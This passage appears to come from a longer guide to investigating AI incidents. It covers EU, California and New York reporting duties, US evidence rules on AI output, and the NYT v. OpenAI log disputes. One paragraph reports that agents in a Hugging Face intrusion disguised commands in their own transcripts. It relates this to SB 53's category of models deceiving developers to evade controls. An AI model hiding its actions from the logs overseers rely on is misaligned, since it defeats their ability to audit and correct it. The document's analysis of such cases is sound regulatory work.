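| EU, Article 26 | A deployer (an organisation using the system) identifies a serious incident | Immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Deployers must also keep logs they control for at least six months |
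| EU, Article 73 | A provider finds a causal link to a serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one | Report immediately, and within 15 days of awareness at the latest. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | A frontier developer discovers a critical safety incident | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
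| New York, RAISE Act | A covered developer learns of a safety incident | Report to the state within 72 hours |

The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act, entered into force on July 27 and changed when the high-risk duties begin. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now begin on December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Articles 12, 19 and 26 follow this timetable.

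Article 73's start date is less certain because the article belongs to a different chapter, which was due to apply from August 2, 2026. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the reporting duty as part of a framework that becomes operational that year. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them start on the postponed dates, so in practice it should have little effect before then. A provider with a serious case in the meantime should take legal advice.

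SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Other duties may apply sooner. Meghnagi and colleagues note that AI incidents affecting essential services, critical processes or computer systems can already trigger notification under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, or DORA, its rules on the digital resilience of financial firms. An insurer in the EU should check DORA before spending much time on Article 73.

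Under the six-month minimum, an operator that deletes ordinary conversations after 90 days would have to keep them longer for a high-risk system if they are part of the logs it must retain.

### The limit on altering a system

Article 73(6) requires the provider to investigate a serious incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

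The provider has to inform the authorities before altering the system, but it does not need their permission. It can probably still put up a maintenance page, copy the documents and replay the context on a separate copy, since none of these steps changes the original. If it wants to remove pages from the live retrieval store one at a time to see which caused the problem, it should first send a short notice describing the planned change and the copies it has made. The notice would also protect the provider if the authorities later asked why the live system no longer matched the one in the incident.

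A provider may need to edit the system prompt within minutes to protect people, but the edit may change how the system responds to every later test. The safest course is to cut off access, save the old prompt, notify the authorities and then make the edit. If cutting off access is dangerous, as it could be for an emergency triage system, the provider should notify the authorities as it makes the edit and record why it couldn't wait.

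### Reporting before the cause is known

Bruder and colleagues summarise the EU definition of a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm. A company therefore seems to need some view of the cause before it knows whether it has an incident to report. But if companies were allowed to wait for proof, they might miss every deadline, and those that investigated most slowly would have the lightest reporting duties.

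The EU AI Act partly solves this by requiring a report once a causal link is reasonably likely, or as soon as one is suspected if someone has died. Article 73(5) also allows an initial, incomplete report, followed by a complete one.

Suppose a hospital's triage system ranks a patient as low priority and the patient dies. Three days after learning of the death, the system's provider finds that a software update had changed how the system scored chest pain. The provider hasn't ruled out that a nurse made a mistake or that the patient would have died even with faster treatment. It should still report at once because it now suspects a link, and it would have had to report by the tenth day in any case. The initial report could give the ranking and the update as observations, describe the link to the death as a suspicion, and list the remaining tests.

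The Act does not give a percentage for "reasonable likelihood", and people may disagree about when a company became aware of an incident of uncertain cause. A prudent company counts the reporting period from when its staff know about both the harm and a plausible connection with the system. Reporting every harmful event near an AI system would overwhelm the authorities, but waiting for a finished causal analysis would defeat the purpose of an initial report.

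The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these questions by August 2, 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until November 7. The draft treats harm as indirect when, for example, a system misreads a medical image and a doctor relies on the result to make a wrong diagnosis. Investigators should check for a final version before filing and should not cite the draft as settled law.

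California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer's judgement. Its reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk and death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. The law has no separate test for suspected causation, so a developer unsure whether its model caused an injury could argue that it has not yet discovered an incident. However, developers may amend a report when they learn more, which makes it easier to file early.

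One of California's categories depends on how investigators interpret a model's behaviour. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some agents in the Hugging Face intrusion disguised commands in their own transcripts. To apply the category to such a case, an investigator would have to decide whether the test was designed to provoke deception and whether the deception showed a materially higher risk.

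The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 started the 72-hour reporting period when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced that December that she had signed the Act, she described the period as starting when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. In a difficult case, those two points could be weeks apart. Developers should work from the final amended text, and treating reasonable belief as the starting point is the safer policy.

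### What courts ask of the evidence

Courts can sometimes decide a case without establishing the technical cause, as the Canadian tribunal did in the Air Canada case. But when the parties dispute the cause, a US federal court will ask whether the evidence is authentic, whether a reliable method produced it, and whether the other side has had a fair chance to test it.

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for authenticity. The party offering an item needs enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify a record generated by an electronic process, so the insurer might not need to call its log administrator as a witness. Matching digests would support the certificate.

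A genuine record can still contain a wrong conclusion, but Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate evidence by showing that a process "produces an accurate result". The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports that a memo to the judges' rules committee criticised this wording for confusing authenticity with reliability.

Rule 702, which covers expert witnesses, is the main rule on reliability. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, is based on enough facts, and applies reliable methods properly to the case. An expert who presented the insurer's replays would have to explain how many runs there were, who scored them, and why results from the current model are relevant to the one that answered the customer.

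What the insurer has to show also depends on what it wants to prove. If it offers the chatbot's answer only to show what the customer read, the answer doesn't have to be true, and the main question is whether the record is authentic. If it offers an AI tool's analysis of its logs as proof of the cause, the main question is whether the tool is reliable.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but not when a party offers the AI's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works.

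The committee's revised draft would apply the Rule 702 standards to such output. The party offering it would have to give the other side reasonable notice and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain the system. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof in place of the expert, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

Under the draft's explanatory note, a court would consider whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. The court would also ask whether independent evaluators and the opposing party had access to the system. The automated fault-finders tested on Who&When would have difficulty meeting those standards, since even the best often identified the wrong step.

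The proposal has stalled. Its history, in Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* and later reports, is:

- On May 2, 2025, the committee voted 8–1 to publish the rule for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed.
- The comment period ran from August 15, 2025, to February 16, 2026.
- On May 7, 2026, the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it.
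- On October 15, it heard experts who, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software.
- On November 3, Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

Even before the October hearing, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Supporters argue that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Critics fear that the rule would make routine evidence such as location data harder to admit, or favour parties who can afford experts. The Department of Justice believes that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence.

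The committee has also drafted, but not proposed, a Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. A party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item would first need evidence to support the claim. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The insurer therefore could not force an inquiry into the customer's screenshot merely by pointing out that AI can produce convincing fakes. Furman reports few examples of courts having to deal with deepfakes, and according to Baker Botts, 15 of 931 judges surveyed had reported a deepfake challenge.

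An investigator can prepare for any of these rules by keeping the scoring instructions and code along with the replays. According to Baker Botts, only a few courts have considered how much of an expert's AI prompts and related work can enter the record, so it is sensible to keep those too. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a model's safety features may make it refuse to analyse hostile text. The investigator should list any logs that a tool refused to read, because they may contain the attack.

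### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of training models on its articles without permission. Its complaint included examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced long passages almost word for word. In a February 2024 filing, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts to get these "highly anomalous" results. The parties disagreed about what the model normally produced and had no agreed record to check.

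Suppose ChatGPT completes an article in 40 of 100 runs when a user pastes in the opening paragraphs, but ordinary users almost never do that. The 40 copies would be good evidence that the model had memorised the text, but poor evidence of how often customers received it. A random sample of conversations would measure ordinary use, but might not reveal that the model could reproduce the article.

The news organisations therefore wanted OpenAI's logs. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep output data that it would otherwise have deleted. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* describes this as an order to retain all ChatGPT logs "indefinitely", including deleted and temporary chats. OpenAI objected that the order weakened its users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it, noting that OpenAI's user agreement allowed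 retention for legal purposes. OpenAI says its duty to keep new chats under the order ended on September 26, 2025.

Wang separately ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations, because preserving the logs did not give the publishers access to them. The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that she considered them relevant both to the alleged infringement and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence.

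OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) report that Wang refused and that Stein affirmed her decision on January 5, 2026. The publishers needed the full sample to check for copies that OpenAI's search might have missed. The conversations were anonymised, and eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* notes that Wang relied on several privacy safeguards. OpenAI says it has complied.

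In March 2026, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs could show what the model produced before the filter reduced the number of copies reaching users. Combining them with later logs could hide a high early rate of copying.

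OpenAI now uses the 20 million conversations in its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief of October 23 in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying. That is about one in 830,000 conversations. If the sample was random and the expert found every copy, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly one in 1.3 million to one in 560,000. OpenAI also says the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates.

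If the search was sound, the figure is strong evidence that verbatim copying was rare in this population. It does not give the rate among conversations in which the user asked for a news article. If only 10,000 conversations contained such a request and all 24 copies came from them, that rate would be one in 417. The count also depends on how long a passage must be to qualify as a copy. At the measured rate, a billion conversations would still produce about 1,200 copies.

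The sample's value also depends on which conversations are missing from it. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations asked for sanctions in July 2026, accusing OpenAI of deleting chat logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work. If people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles were more likely to delete their chats, the surviving conversations would understate the copying. OpenAI denies violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its search abilities. The sanctions could bar it from relying on the 20 million conversations (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*), which would remove its main measurement of ordinary use.

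Stein had not ruled on the parties' requests for summary judgment, a decision without a full trial, when Rijo (2026) reported on the case on November 2 in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The publishers' request covers only training. In *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*, CNA expects such cases to depend on whether AI companies made fair use of copyrighted material. The court could therefore decide much of this case without determining how often ChatGPT copied an article.
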